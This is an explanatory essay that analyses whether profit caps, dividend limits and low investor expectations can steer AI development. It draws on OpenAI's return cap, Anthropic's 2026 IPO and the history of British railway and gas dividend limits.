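# Can limits on profit, or low expectations set with investors, steer the development of a transformative technology?

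## What a profit limit is, and what it would mean to steer a technology

A profit limit is any rule or contract that stops the owners of a business from keeping earnings above a set level. Governments have imposed such limits on railways, gas and telephone companies, weapons makers and drug firms, usually to protect customers or taxpayers from high prices. In recent years, a few developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have limited their investors' returns or warned investors that a public mission may come before profit. The hope behind these newer arrangements is that a company under less pressure to earn would develop a powerful technology differently, perhaps more slowly or in a safer form.

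The question now centers on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). It removed the cap in 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered its shares to the public and warned that its mission may cost shareholders money. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

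A limit on what investors may receive in ten or twenty years, or a warning to shareholders that returns may be low, can change a technology only by changing someone's decisions. An investor might put in less money, for example, or a manager might feel free to hold back a product that would have sold well. To have steered the technology, either device must have led someone with control over money or design to choose differently.

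### The kinds of profit limit

We can compare most kinds of profit limit using one imaginary company. Its owners have invested $1 billion, and it costs $300 million a year to run. Without a limit, it could charge its customers $500 million a year, for a profit of $200 million.

Under *rate-of-return regulation*, a regulator sets prices so that a firm earns a permitted percentage on the capital it has invested. If a company has invested $1 billion and has costs of $300 million, a permitted return of 8 percent allows it a profit of $80 million, so the regulator sets prices that bring in $380 million. If the company could have charged $500 million without regulation, customers keep the other $120 million. Because the ceiling is a percentage of capital, the permitted profit rises by $40 million if the owners invest a further $500 million.

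With a *price cap*, the regulator limits prices for some years and lets the firm keep what it saves by cutting costs. Suppose the regulator starts from the same $380 million and the company cuts its running costs to $260 million. Its profit rises from $80 million to $120 million and stays there until the next review, when the regulator can lower prices again. Between reviews, the cap hardly limits profit, and this is deliberate because it gives the firm a reason to cut costs.

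A *dividend limit* caps the yearly payment to shareholders at a percentage of their capital. With a 10 percent limit, the imaginary company can pay out $100 million of its $200 million profit. It can save or spend the rest, unless the law also requires it to cut prices.

A *return cap* is a contractual limit on the total an investor may receive, stated as a multiple of the sum invested. Under OpenAI's first cap, the usual example, an investor who put in $1 million could get back no more than $100 million (Fortune, 2024). The cap doesn't limit annual returns, which depend on how quickly the investor reaches it. An investor who reaches 100 times in ten years has earned about 58 percent a year, while one who needs twenty years has earned about 26 percent. A 10 percent dividend limit is also called a limit on profit, but it is far stricter. The same $1 million would bring in at most $100,000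 a year, and the dividends would take a thousand years to add up to $100 million.

A *profits tax* takes a share of profit for the government. The version closest to a true limit is an excess-profits tax, which applies only to profit above some normal return. Suppose the rate is 80 percent on everything over 8 percent of capital. Of the company's $200 million profit, $120 million is then excess. The government takes $96 million of that, and the owners keep the other $24 million. They still gain 20 cents from each further dollar of profit, so the tax weakens the motive to earn more without removing it.

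The *windfall clause* is a newer idea, specific to AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues measure the size of those profits against the world's economic output. Suppose that output is $120 trillion and a firm has pledged half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of it. The firm would owe nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit each year, and would owe $150 billion on a profit of $1.5 trillion.

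The kinds differ as much in who controls them as in what they count.

| Kind of limit | Who sets it | Who can lift it | Who receives the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-return regulation | A regulator | The regulator or the legislature | Customers, through lower prices |
| Price cap | A regulator | The regulator or the legislature | The firm until the next review, then customers |
| Dividend limit | A legislature, or the founders in the company's charter | The legislature, or whoever may amend the charter | The company itself, or customers if the law requires lower prices |
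| Return cap | The company and each investor, by contract | The same parties | Whoever the contract names; at OpenAI, its nonprofit parent |
| Profits tax | A legislature | The legislature | The treasury |
| Windfall clause | The firm, by a pledge | The firm, unless the pledge gives others a right to enforce it | The causes or people named in the pledge |

The third column matters because who must agree to a change depends on the kind of limit. A railway company that wanted to change its dividend limit had to persuade a parliament, while a company with a return cap has to persuade its own investors, who gain if the cap is removed, and whichever party would receive the excess. Economists call that party the *residual claimant* because it receives whatever is left after everyone with a fixed or capped claim has taken their share. At OpenAI the residual claimant was the nonprofit, which also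 controlled the company. OpenAI left itself some room for changes from the start, writing that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

### Profit, dividends and the price of a share

An owner can make money from a company in more than one way, and most profit limits cover only some of them. *Accounting profit* is revenue minus the costs that accounting rules assign to the same period. *Dividends* are cash that the company pays to its shareholders. A *share-price gain* is how much more an investor sells a share for than they paid for it, and that money comes from the buyer rather than the company.

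A company can report a loss while its cash flow is positive and its investors make money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion but had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced the loss to a rise in the company's stock, which forced it to revalue notes that were in effect already shares and count the increase as a loss. He also headed one part of his commentary "There Will Be No Dividends", but investors could make money without them. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to DMNews (2026), in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, so anyone who had bought at $83 and sold at the close made $14.17 a share, or 17 percent.

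Investors can make large gains from a company that reinvests everything, even under a profit limit. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 0.1 percent of a young firm with $1 billion in yearly revenue, which values the firm at $10 billion. The firm spends all its revenue on wages, research and rented computers, which all count as costs of the year. Five years later its revenue is $10 billion, it still spends all of it, and buyers still value it at ten times revenue. If the firm has issued no new shares, the investor sells the stake for $100 million, a gain of $90 million. The firm has shown no profit in those five years, so an excess-profits tax of 80 percent, or even 100 percent, has collected nothing. It has also paid no dividend, so a dividend limit has had nothing to restrict.

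Unlike the other limits, a return cap can limit this investor's profit, provided that the cap still applies after the stake is sold. With a cap of five times the original $10 million, the stake can never pay its successive owners more than $50 million in total, so no sensible buyer will pay $100 million for it.

If buyers firmly believe in a limit on future dividends, it still affects an investor who sells today, because it lowers the price they will pay. The buyer pays $100 million in the expectation of large profits and dividends later. Suppose instead that everybody knows a share can never pay more than $5 a year, and that investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere at similar risk. That 10 percent is the *cost of capital*, the lowest return they will accept, and at that rate the share is worth at most $50. If buyers think the limit will be gone in a few years, most of this effect disappears.

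### Telling investors to expect less

*Expectation setting* also works on investors' beliefs. It means telling investors, before they buy, that returns may be limited or late, or that the company may sacrifice returns to a mission. It takes two forms, which are easy to confuse because in both, a company tells investors something discouraging.

Low expectations can be written into a contract. Everyone who invested in or worked for OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019 signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their financial stake. OpenAI put this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. An investor who signs such an agreement gives up a ground for complaint, and a manager can cite it to justify delaying a product.

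The other form is a disclosure, which binds nobody and usually appears in the prospectus, the document a company must give to potential buyers of its shares. Chakravorti (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the modern prospectus grew out of the railway manias and was meant to tell investors what could go wrong for them. A company that warns buyers its mission may reduce profits has protected itself against the charge of hiding that fact, but it has not promised to reduce any profits. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) pointed out for the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

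The *public benefit corporation* falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has this duty on the cover page. The obligation is real, but the directors decide how much weight to give each interest. Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought the obligation left the company wide leeway in how to measure the public benefit.

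Even a contract needs someone who can enforce it. Anthropic has a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, with the right to elect most of its directors. But *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside shareholders can ask a court to uphold the trust's terms only if they have together held at least 10 percent of a defined block of votes for a full year, and they must keep that holding throughout the case. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so few shareholders could ever qualify.

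### Pace, direction and care

To *steer* a technology is to change its pace, its direction or the care people take with it. On a railway, pace is the miles of track laid in a year, direction includes the choice of routes and gauge, and care shows in the brakes and signals. For AI, pace is how soon a more capable model follows the last one, and direction is which systems a developer builds and for whom. Care includes testing before a release and being willing to cancel it if the tests go badly.

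Developing a technology quickly often conflicts with developing it carefully. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures, a passage highlighted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Sharma describes how this conflict would look inside a company, where the safety team wants more testing, the sales team has promised delivery, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma advises working out, before any launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. This is also a useful way to think about profit limits, which can lead to more care only if they make such a delay easier for somebody to accept.

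Sharing the gains from a technology is different from steering its development. OpenAI said its return cap was meant to ensure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and the windfall clause report is subtitled *Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good*. Both aims concern who gets the money. A company could give every dollar above its cap to charity and still release the same product on the same day, after the same tests. It could also delay a release for a year out of caution and leave its owners as rich as before. Evidence that a limit redistributed money is therefore not evidence that it steered development, though the two are connected if the prospect of the money drove the company's decisions.

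Steering one company is also different from steering a technology. If one developer slows down and its rivals do not, customers may get similar systems from a rival at about the same time. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University raised this worry with Ortutay, asking whether American developers would loosen their safeguards as Chinese competitors offered models with fewer. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic holds that most measures to slow the most advanced AI are effective only if the whole industry adopts them. A limit on one firm might still change a technology's direction if that firm builds something that others copy, but it is much less likely to change the pace.

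### Four questions to put to each case

We can't observe how the telephone would have developed without the regulator, but we can use the historical record to ask narrower questions about who paid for development, who chose its direction, whether the profit limit ever constrained the firm, and how the firm responded when it did.

A limit on investors' returns has the most effect where investors supply the money. If a government or captive customers are paying, the work will go on even if investors are disappointed. A company that has raised a lot from investors may still cover much of its spending with money from customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion on hand, which suggests that customers had covered much of its spending up to then.

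Who chose the direction matters because profit limits are usually combined with other controls. OpenAI's profit cap came with control by a nonprofit board. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. If OpenAI had then turned down a profitable but risky product, the decision might have been due entirely to the board, not the cap.

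A limit is *binding* when the firm or its investors reach it, so that it changes what they receive. An investor whose stake has grown fiftyfold under a cap of 100 times has lost nothing to the cap. A limit that hasn't been reached may still have had an effect earlier, if investors saw it coming and offered less money or asked for a higher multiple. Evidence of that should be in the terms they agreed to. The people who can lift a limit have the strongest reason to do so just before it starts to bind, and if they lift it then, there is no record of what it would have done.

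Suppose a profit limit binds, and a firm has $50 million it may not pay to its owners. It can cut prices, raise salaries, build a laboratory, spend another year on safety trials, or hire lawyers to get the limit raised. The owners receive the same amount in every case, but only the laboratory and the trials directly affect the technology.

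## How a ceiling on returns changes what investors and managers choose

Investors in young technology companies expect to lose money on most of them and to make it back on a few. A ceiling on returns applies only to those few, but it can change which companies look worth backing at the start.

### The investor's calculation

An investor who can spread money over many projects will back one if its expected return, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, exceeds the cost of capital. Under a return cap, the investor counts each outcome at its full return or at the cap, whichever is smaller. Let *R* be the multiple of the original investment that a project pays back, *C* the cap, and *k* the cost of capital over the same period, also written as a multiple. The investor backs the project if

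E[min(*R*, *C*)] > *k*.

A risky project might have a 90 percent chance of returning nothing, a 9 percent chance of returning 5 times the investment and a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the expected return is 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 10.45 times the investment, and 10 of that comes from the 1 percent chance of the largest payoff. Capping returns at 100 times the investment lowers the expected return to 1.45 times. Capping them at 20 times lowers it to 0.65 times, so investors would expect to lose about a third of their money and would not invest.

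A second, safer project has a 50 percent chance of returning 3 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected multiple is 1.5. If both projects take two years and investors can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, *k* is 1.21.

| Cap | Expected multiple of the risky project | Expected multiple of the safer project | What the investor backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.45 | 1.50 | The risky project |
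| 500 times | 5.45 | 1.50 | The risky project |
| 100 times | 1.45 | 1.50 | The safer project |
| 20 times | 0.65 | 1.50 | The safer project |
| 2 times | 0.20 | 1.00 | Neither |

The 100-times cap reverses the ranking, which is the theoretical case for using a cap to steer development. A cap could also change how investors influence founders. In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists push founders to take gambles they would rather avoid, since founders can't spread their risk across many companies. In return, the venture capitalists offer founders some early cash, job security and a soft landing if the company fails. A cap low enough to matter would give venture capitalists less reason to offer this deal.

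How low a cap must be to change investors' choice depends on the odds they assign to the largest payoff. In the example, investors who put the chance of the 1,000-fold outcome at 1 percent prefer the risky project until the cap falls to 105 times their investment. Below 76 times, the project can't attract money even if it has no competitor. Investors who put the chance at 2 percent prefer the risky project until the cap falls to about 52 times. Whoever sets the cap would have to guess these private estimates.

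A cap can also take a large share of the expected return without changing any decision, as the 500-times cap does. TechCrunch reported a similar concern about OpenAI's first cap, that 100 times was a limit in name only. But investors reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove its caps, and Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* takes this as a sign that investors still expected enormous profits.

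In this example, "safer" refers only to the investor's money. The long shot might be a harmless medicine, and the dependable earner might be a product that injures people. A cap leads to more care only if the projects with the largest possible returns are also the most dangerous.

### Who receives the excess, and who bears the harm

The 100-times cap reduces the investor's expected return on the risky project by 9 dollars for each dollar invested, and that money goes to the residual claimant. The residual claimant gets nothing from the safer project, which never pays more than 3 times the investment. It also invested no money, so it has none to lose. If this party controls the company and wants money, even for an excellent cause, it has a stronger financial reason to gamble than the investors ever had.

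A nonprofit in that position may care about more than money and turn down a dangerous project. But it can do so because it controls the company, and the cap at most reduces the number of investors who object.

Limited liability creates another difficulty, because shareholders can lose what they invested but don't normally have to pay for harm the company does beyond that. If the risky project also has a 1 percent chance of causing outsiders damage worth 2,000 times the investment, the expected damage is $20 for each dollar invested, almost twice the project's expected return. The investor's expected return per dollar is still $10.45 without a cap and $1.45 with one, because other people bear the damage. The cap also doesn't discourage a dangerous shortcut whose reward lies below it. If skipping a year of tests would raise the investors' return from 4 times their investment to 5 times, they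 have the same reason to approve it under a 100-times cap as under none.

A cap can even turn an investor against spending on safety. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, imagines a company with an expected sale value of $100 million and two equal shareholders, each with a veto over safety decisions. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million because the savings don't cover the cost. On average the feature adds $5 million, so a shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million and votes for it. A shareholder whose return is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, an expected loss of $2.5 million.

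In Weiss's example, a cap of $500 million does not change the shareholder's vote, but a cap of $5 million makes the payout the same in every case. The shareholder is then financially indifferent, so even a slight concern for the public would produce a vote for safety. This is the most favorable case for a cap, but a shareholder who is certain to reach the limit also has no financial reason to invest more.

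The capped shareholder opposes the safety feature because it is a gamble. Many precautions work more like insurance. Suppose the same company is equally likely to be worth $140 million or $60 million without further testing, but would certainly be worth $96 million with it. On average, testing costs the uncapped shareholder $2 million, while the shareholder with the $50 million cap gains $8 million, because a certain $48 million replaces an even chance of $50 million or $30 million. Whether a cap encourages care therefore depends on whether the precaution narrows or widens the range of outcomes.

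Profit can also give a developer a reason to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer AI, and the developer can recover some of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition among the businesses generally increases the developer's safety spending. A limit that stopped the developer from keeping the higher fees would weaken this motive. In the model, the developer has no comparable reason to prevent harm to people who are not customers, and the usual worry about profit is strongest for that kind of harm.

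Some investors care more about strategic benefits, such as early access to a technology or a customer for their own products, than about the returns that a cap limits. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the money that went into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October, according to figures Weiss cites. A company that wants early access to a new model has a reason to hurry its developer even after the company's returns have reached the cap.

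### What managers do with profit that owners may not keep

Managers, too, want things that a profit limit doesn't cover. They may want power, or to be the first to build something. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, mentions prestige as a possible substitute for money when managers don't receive the full reward for their decisions.

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, explain how a limit on profit encourages managers and owners to pursue things other than money. They assume that managers and owners also value comfort, status and pleasant company, and that people take more of anything that becomes cheaper. In an ordinary company, a million dollars spent on handsome offices costs the owners a million dollars of profit. If a regulated company is already earning more than it may keep, the owners would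 have to give up that million anyway, so the offices cost them nothing. Under an 80 percent tax on excess profit, the offices would cost them $200,000. A limit on profit can therefore lead a company to spend more on such things even if its managers and owners have the same tastes as those of an ordinary company.

Alchian and Kessel expected managers at the limit to spend more on staff, expense accounts, long vacations and secure jobs, and to reinvest more of the company's money in ways that raised their own standing. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Gary Becker suggested a way to measure the effect. For example, suppose a monopoly with $100 of capital could make $10 a year in an economy where investors normally earn 5 percent. The government lets the owner keep only $5, and the owner takes another $3 worth of benefits through the business. A buyer who valued those benefits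 equally would pay $160 for the firm, since the $8 total is 5 percent of $160. The buyer's cash return would be only about 3 percent, and the gap of about 2 percentage points below the normal return measures the value of the benefits.

The paper's evidence is thin. Alchian and Kessel tested one prediction, that managers would discriminate in hiring more often where they could not keep the profit from hiring fairly. In a sample of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36 percent were Jewish, but among the 74 who worked in finance, insurance, real estate, transport, communications and utilities, the figure was under 18 percent. This fits the prediction, but those industries may have excluded Jewish applicants for other reasons, and the data don't separate firms that had reached a profit limit from firms that had not.

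The reasoning is still useful here because managers could spend the money that owners cannot keep in ways that change a technology. Alchian and Kessel included gifts to science and education among the likely purchases, and a research laboratory or a longer safety trial would fit the same logic. A chief executive who wanted above all to be first could spend the same money on speed. The limit leaves the choice to the managers' tastes, but only while it binds. When a company earns less than its permitted profit, waste costs the owners money again. Alchian and Kessel therefore expected utilities to cut such spending if inflation raised their costs faster than regulators raised their prices.

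They also thought that a ceiling could discourage expansion. A utility that builds ahead of demand can keep only the permitted profit if customers come, but it may have to bear the loss if they don't, so it does better to wait until the authorities insist. (The incentive can run the other way under rate-of-return regulation, where a larger investment raises the permitted profit.)

Debt restrains managers in a different way. Grossman and Hart argue that managers who would lose their perks in a bankruptcy have a reason to seek profit, and a stronger one when the company owes a lot. Hart and Moore (1994), in *Debt and Seniority*, add that a company with heavy long-term debt will find it hard to raise money for new investments, because its existing creditors would be repaid first. Heavy debt might slow a company's growth more than a limit on dividends would, since a dividend limit can leave managers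 with more cash to spend.

### How much of the reward for invention a limit removes

How a profit limit affects invention depends partly on what the inventor already earns. Arrow compared a monopolist protected from new competitors with an inventor who licenses a discovery to a competitive industry. Let *P* be the monopolist's profit before a cost-saving invention and *P′* its profit afterwards. The monopolist gains only *P′* − *P*, because it was already making *P*. In Arrow's model, the inventor, who had no such profit to lose, can collect royalties equal to all of *P′* if the invention cuts costs so far that even a monopolist would charge less than the old competitive price. If *P* is $60 million a year and *P′* is $100 million, the monopolist gains $40 million a year and the inventor gains $100 million.

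With a smaller invention, the inventor can charge a royalty no higher than the saving on each unit, because firms could otherwise return to the old method. The inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, because a competitive industry produces more units on which to collect the royalty.

A profit limit discourages improvements by a protected monopolist more than inventions by an outside inventor. If nobody may earn more than $80 million a year from the product, the monopolist's gain from inventing falls by half, to $20 million, while the inventor's falls by a fifth, to $80 million. With a limit of $60 million, the monopolist gains nothing and the inventor still gains $60 million. Arrow would not have counted every dominant firm as a protected monopolist, since he treated a temporary lead that newcomers could overtake as closer to competition. A leading AI developer with several close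 rivals resembles a temporary leader more than a protected monopolist.

Arrow concluded more broadly that private companies invest too little in research even when nobody limits their profits. Research is risky, other people can use the results without paying, and any price on knowledge keeps some people from using it. He thought governments or other bodies not governed by profit and loss would have to finance part of the research. A profit limit makes the shortfall worse unless someone else funds the research.

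The shortfall could be large, because innovators keep so little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers. At that rate, an innovation worth $100 billion to society brings its developer $2.2 billion. A limit that takes half of the developer's profit gives other people an extra $1.1 billion. If the limit also delays the innovation by a year, society loses about $5 billion, assuming we value benefits a year away at 5 percent less.

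This comparison counts against profit limits for most technologies, but only if getting the technology sooner is better. A year's delay is worthwhile if the extra work would prevent more than $5 billion of harm. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy, and a company that dominates an important technology might keep much more than 2 percent.

### Whether investors believe the limit

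All these calculations assume that the return cap will still be in force when the money comes in. People usually set a cap before they know whether a technology will work, and they may want to change it later.

The residual claimant, who receives any returns above the cap, may want to raise the cap when capital is scarce. If a company has spent its first investors' money, needs far more, and new investors refuse to accept the cap, the residual claimant can insist on the cap and risk the company's failure, or give up part of the excess and keep a claim on a company that survives. Raising the cap may be the better choice even for a charity that wants as much money as possible for its cause.

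Early investors can foresee this. In the example, the risky project is worth 1.45 times the investment if the 100-times cap holds and 10.45 times if someone removes the cap before the payout. If *q* is the probability of removal, the expected multiple is 1.45 + 9*q*, which exceeds the safer project's 1.5 once *q* is above about 0.6 percent. A 1 in 100 chance of removal is therefore enough to give the risky project the higher expected return again. Under the stricter 20-times cap, the chance would have to be about 9 percent.

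A cap that rises by agreement can have a similar effect. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that OpenAI's cap would increase by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten years, and an investor in the example would again choose the risky project.

Once investors have built a railway, a legislature faces the opposite temptation, to lower the permitted return, because it will still have the railway and the investors can't recover their money by taking up the track. If investors in the risky project think there is a chance *t* that somebody will cut the cap from 100 times to 20 times after success, its expected multiple is 1.45 − 0.8*t*. When *t* reaches 30 percent, this falls to the 1.21 that they could get elsewhere, and they stop investing, even if everyone intends to keep the original terms.

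A voluntary pledge raises the same problem among competing companies. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) stress in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that firms must believe the commitments are credible. In their model, however, firms rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

A government that expects to need more private money has some reason to keep its promises to earlier investors, because later ones will look at its record. That reason weakens once most of the railways are built.

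## Railways and gas companies: dividend limits from 1844 to 1933

In 1844 Britain still had most of its railways to build, and it relied on private investors to pay for them. A profit limit that took effect immediately might have scared those investors away. Parliament chose a limit that could not apply to a new line for 21 years.

### Britain's 10 percent threshold

The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* gave the Treasury two powers over passenger lines that Parliament approved from that year onward, both available about 21 years after a line's approval. If the line's profits had averaged at least 10 percent of its paid-up share capital over the previous three years, the Treasury could lower its fares and freight charges by an amount likely to bring profits down to 10 percent. It could also buy the line, whatever it earned, for 25 times its average yearly profit. Earlier proposals, which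 The Victorian Web reproduces, would have set the waiting period at only 15 years.

Using the first power could have cost taxpayers a lot, because the Treasury had to guarantee the 10 percent. Suppose a company with £1 million of share capital was earning £150,000 a year, and the Treasury cut its charges to bring profit down to £100,000. If a slump then reduced profit to £60,000, taxpayers would owe the company £40,000 for that year. The government could not withdraw the guarantee for another 21 years unless the company agreed. Shareholders with a guaranteed 10 percent would also have had little reason to care whether the trains ran cheaply.

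The power to buy hardly limited profit. A line earning 10 percent would have cost the state £250 for every £100 of capital, and a line earning 15 percent would have cost £375. Before using either power, the government needed another Act of Parliament to provide the money. Lines that Parliament had approved before 1844, including the main lines from London to Birmingham and Bristol, were exempt.

No government ever used either power. The first lines became subject to them in 1866, and a royal commission advised against buying the railways the following year. The state took the railways over in 1948 under a different law.

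The boom in railway shares known as the Railway Mania began almost as soon as the Act had passed, and within three years Parliament had approved thousands of miles of new line. The limit gave people little reason to stop investing. If investors wanted a return of 5 percent, a £100 share that paid £15 a year forever was worth £300 to them. If they expected the Treasury to cut the payment to £10 after 21 years, it was still worth £264. A share that they expected to pay £8 a year lost no value. The Act's 10 percent threshold may have encouraged investors to expect 10 percent, but low interest rates and good dividends on the older lines are a simpler explanation for the boom.

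Most of the lines built in those years never came near the 10 percent limit, so it gave their companies no reason to act differently. Private investors paid for the lines, and promoters chose the routes and asked Parliament to approve each one.

The same Act's direct rules changed the trains much sooner. From November 1, 1844, the companies it covered had to run at least one cheap train in each direction every weekday. The train had to average at least 12 miles an hour including stops, and its carriages needed seats and protection from the weather. Third-class passengers paid no more than a penny a mile. A company that refused faced a penalty of up to £20 a day.

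Parliament later improved railway safety in the same way. In June 1889, runaway carriages from an excursion train collided with another train near Armagh, in Ireland, and about 80 people died. By the end of August, Parliament had empowered the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, to order companies to fit continuous automatic brakes to their passenger trains. There is no comparable evidence that the 10 percent threshold affected brakes, signals or speed, and it is hard to see how it could have.

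### How gas companies got around their limit

Unlike the new railways, gas companies reached their dividend limit. Parliament usually limited their dividends to 10 percent a year, or 7 percent on some of their capital. By the 1860s, a writer in one of Charles Dickens's magazines, now on Dickens Journals Online, reported that London's companies had reached "handsome dividends (ten per cent and more)" and asked them for better light in return.

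Because the limit was a percentage of capital, a company could pay out more money by raising more capital. Under a 10 percent limit, a company with £1 million of capital and £140,000 of profit could pay out only £100,000. If it sold its shareholders another £400,000 of shares, it could pay out the full £140,000, even if it had no use for the new money. Shareholders would be glad to buy the new shares at face value. When investors will accept a 5 percent return, a £100 share that reliably pays £10 a year sells for about £200, so a shareholder who bought one for £100 would immediately gain about £100.

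This is known as padding the capital, and it costs a company even less if it can count shares that nobody has fully paid for. Parliament had guarded against that in 1844 by measuring railway profits against paid-up capital. UK Parliament's *Gasworks Clauses Act, 1871* required gas companies to state in their yearly accounts how much shareholders had paid on each class of shares and the highest dividend the law allowed on that class. These accounts could show whether shareholders had paid in the capital a company claimed, but not whether the company needed a new gasholder it had built.

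A company could also let its costs rise. Alchian and Kessel later argued that waste costs the owners nothing once they have reached their limit. In June 1875 The Spectator complained that the 10 percent rule gave London's gas companies an interest in doing what it called "call up needless capital, waste as much money as they can" and in charging the highest price they could get. The magazine sided with the customers, and its accusation isn't evidence of how much the companies wasted, but it does show that people at the time understood the incentive. Parliament was already considering a remedy.

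### The sliding scale

The remedy was to let dividends rise when the price of gas fell. A parliamentary committee proposed a middle price of 3 shillings and 6 pence for gas, usually sold by the 1,000 cubic feet. A company that charged a shilling more could pay its shareholders only 5 percent, while one that charged a shilling less could pay 15 percent. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Parliament first applied the new provisions to two London companies. An 1876 bill extended them to the much larger Gas Light and Coke Company.

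The terms varied by company. Under one gas company's Act of 1900, each penny off the price of 1,000 cubic feet entitled shareholders to another 2 shillings and 8 pence a year on every £100 of stock. With 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, a cut of sixpence was worth 16 shillings, or 0.8 percent. If the company had £1 million of stock and sold 2 billion cubic feet a year, a sixpenny cut would save its customers £50,000 and let it pay its shareholders another £8,000. The company had to fund both sums by making gas more cheaply or selling more of it, so its owners now had a reason to reduce waste.

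Some companies gave their workers the same incentive. The *Report on profit-sharing and labour co-partnership in the United Kingdom* found that in nearly all the gas companies' bonus schemes, the bonus rate rose as the price of gas fell.

A sliding scale could also have rewarded a company for selling worse gas at a lower price, so Parliament needed a standard of quality. The committee's price was for "16-candle" gas, a measure of how brightly it burned, and London's companies had been under a legal minimum of 12 candles since 1860. According to *Modern Gasworks Practice*, an engineering handbook, Parliament replaced the test of brightness with one of heating value when customers began to use more gas for heating. These standards directly determined what kind of gas a company had to make, while the dividend rules affected only how much its owners gained by making it cheaply.

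It is harder to tell whether the sliding scale made gas production more efficient. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords pointed out in July 1876 that gas was getting cheaper to make "every day" and that dividends would therefore rise under the new scale. If costs would have fallen anyway, the scale rewarded shareholders for progress it had not caused. The price of gas also depended on things managers did not control. In 1892 the Gas Light and Coke Company proposed a dividend of 12 percent, more than the old limit allowed, even though it had raised its price. According to a report of its half-yearly meeting, reproduced by The Open University, the company raised the price because of a heavy fall in the price of the coke and other by-products it sold.

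To show that the scale improved gas making, we would need a comparison of similar companies with and without it, or evidence that managers adopted a new process because of it. The debates and company reports contain neither.

The scale became a burden to investors during the First World War, when higher costs forced prices up and so pushed dividends down. A 1918 bill recorded in Hansard let companies in this position suspend the scale and charge enough to pay a reduced dividend. In 1920 Parliament guaranteed the South Metropolitan Gas Company the right to pay at least 5 percent on old capital and 6 percent on new capital, even if its price rose above the standard. Parliament changed the terms when they became too harsh to attract the investors that gas companies still needed.

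### America takes back half the excess

The United States tried a different kind of limit in 1920, after its railways had been built. The federal government had run them during the First World War and was returning them to their owners, many of whom were short of money. Competing railways had to charge the same rates, because customers would otherwise choose the cheapest line. But rates high enough to keep a weak railway in business would give a strong one large profits.

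The US Congress dealt with this through the "recapture" clause of the *Transportation Act of 1920*. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, set rates meant to give the railways as a group a fair return of 6 percent on the value of their property. A railway that earned more had to give half of the excess to the commission, which would lend the money to railways that needed it. The other half went into the railway's own reserve, which it could use only to cover dividends, interest and rent in years when it earned less than 6 percent. Once the reserve equaled 5 percent of the value of its property, the railway could spend its half as it liked, so the clause then worked like a 50 percent tax on excess profit.

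The Dayton-Goose Creek Railway, a small Texas line, refused to pay and argued that the government was taking its property. The US Supreme Court ruled against it in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway Company v. United States* (1924), holding that the railway had only ever held the excess as a trustee, and that people who invest in a public service cannot expect "either high or speculative dividends". Even after paying the commission its half, the company would still have about 8 percent, which implies that it had earned about 10.

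The court had approved the principle, but the commission still had to decide what each railway was worth. A higher valuation would let a railway keep more profit, just as padded capital had for gas companies. A railway that earned $60,000 was at the limit if its property was worth $1 million, but well below it if the property was worth $2 million. Valuations could differ by that much depending on the method. In a 1929 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis noted that the country's railways had valued their investment at about $19 billion in 1920, while rebuilding them at that year's prices would have cost more than $40 billion.

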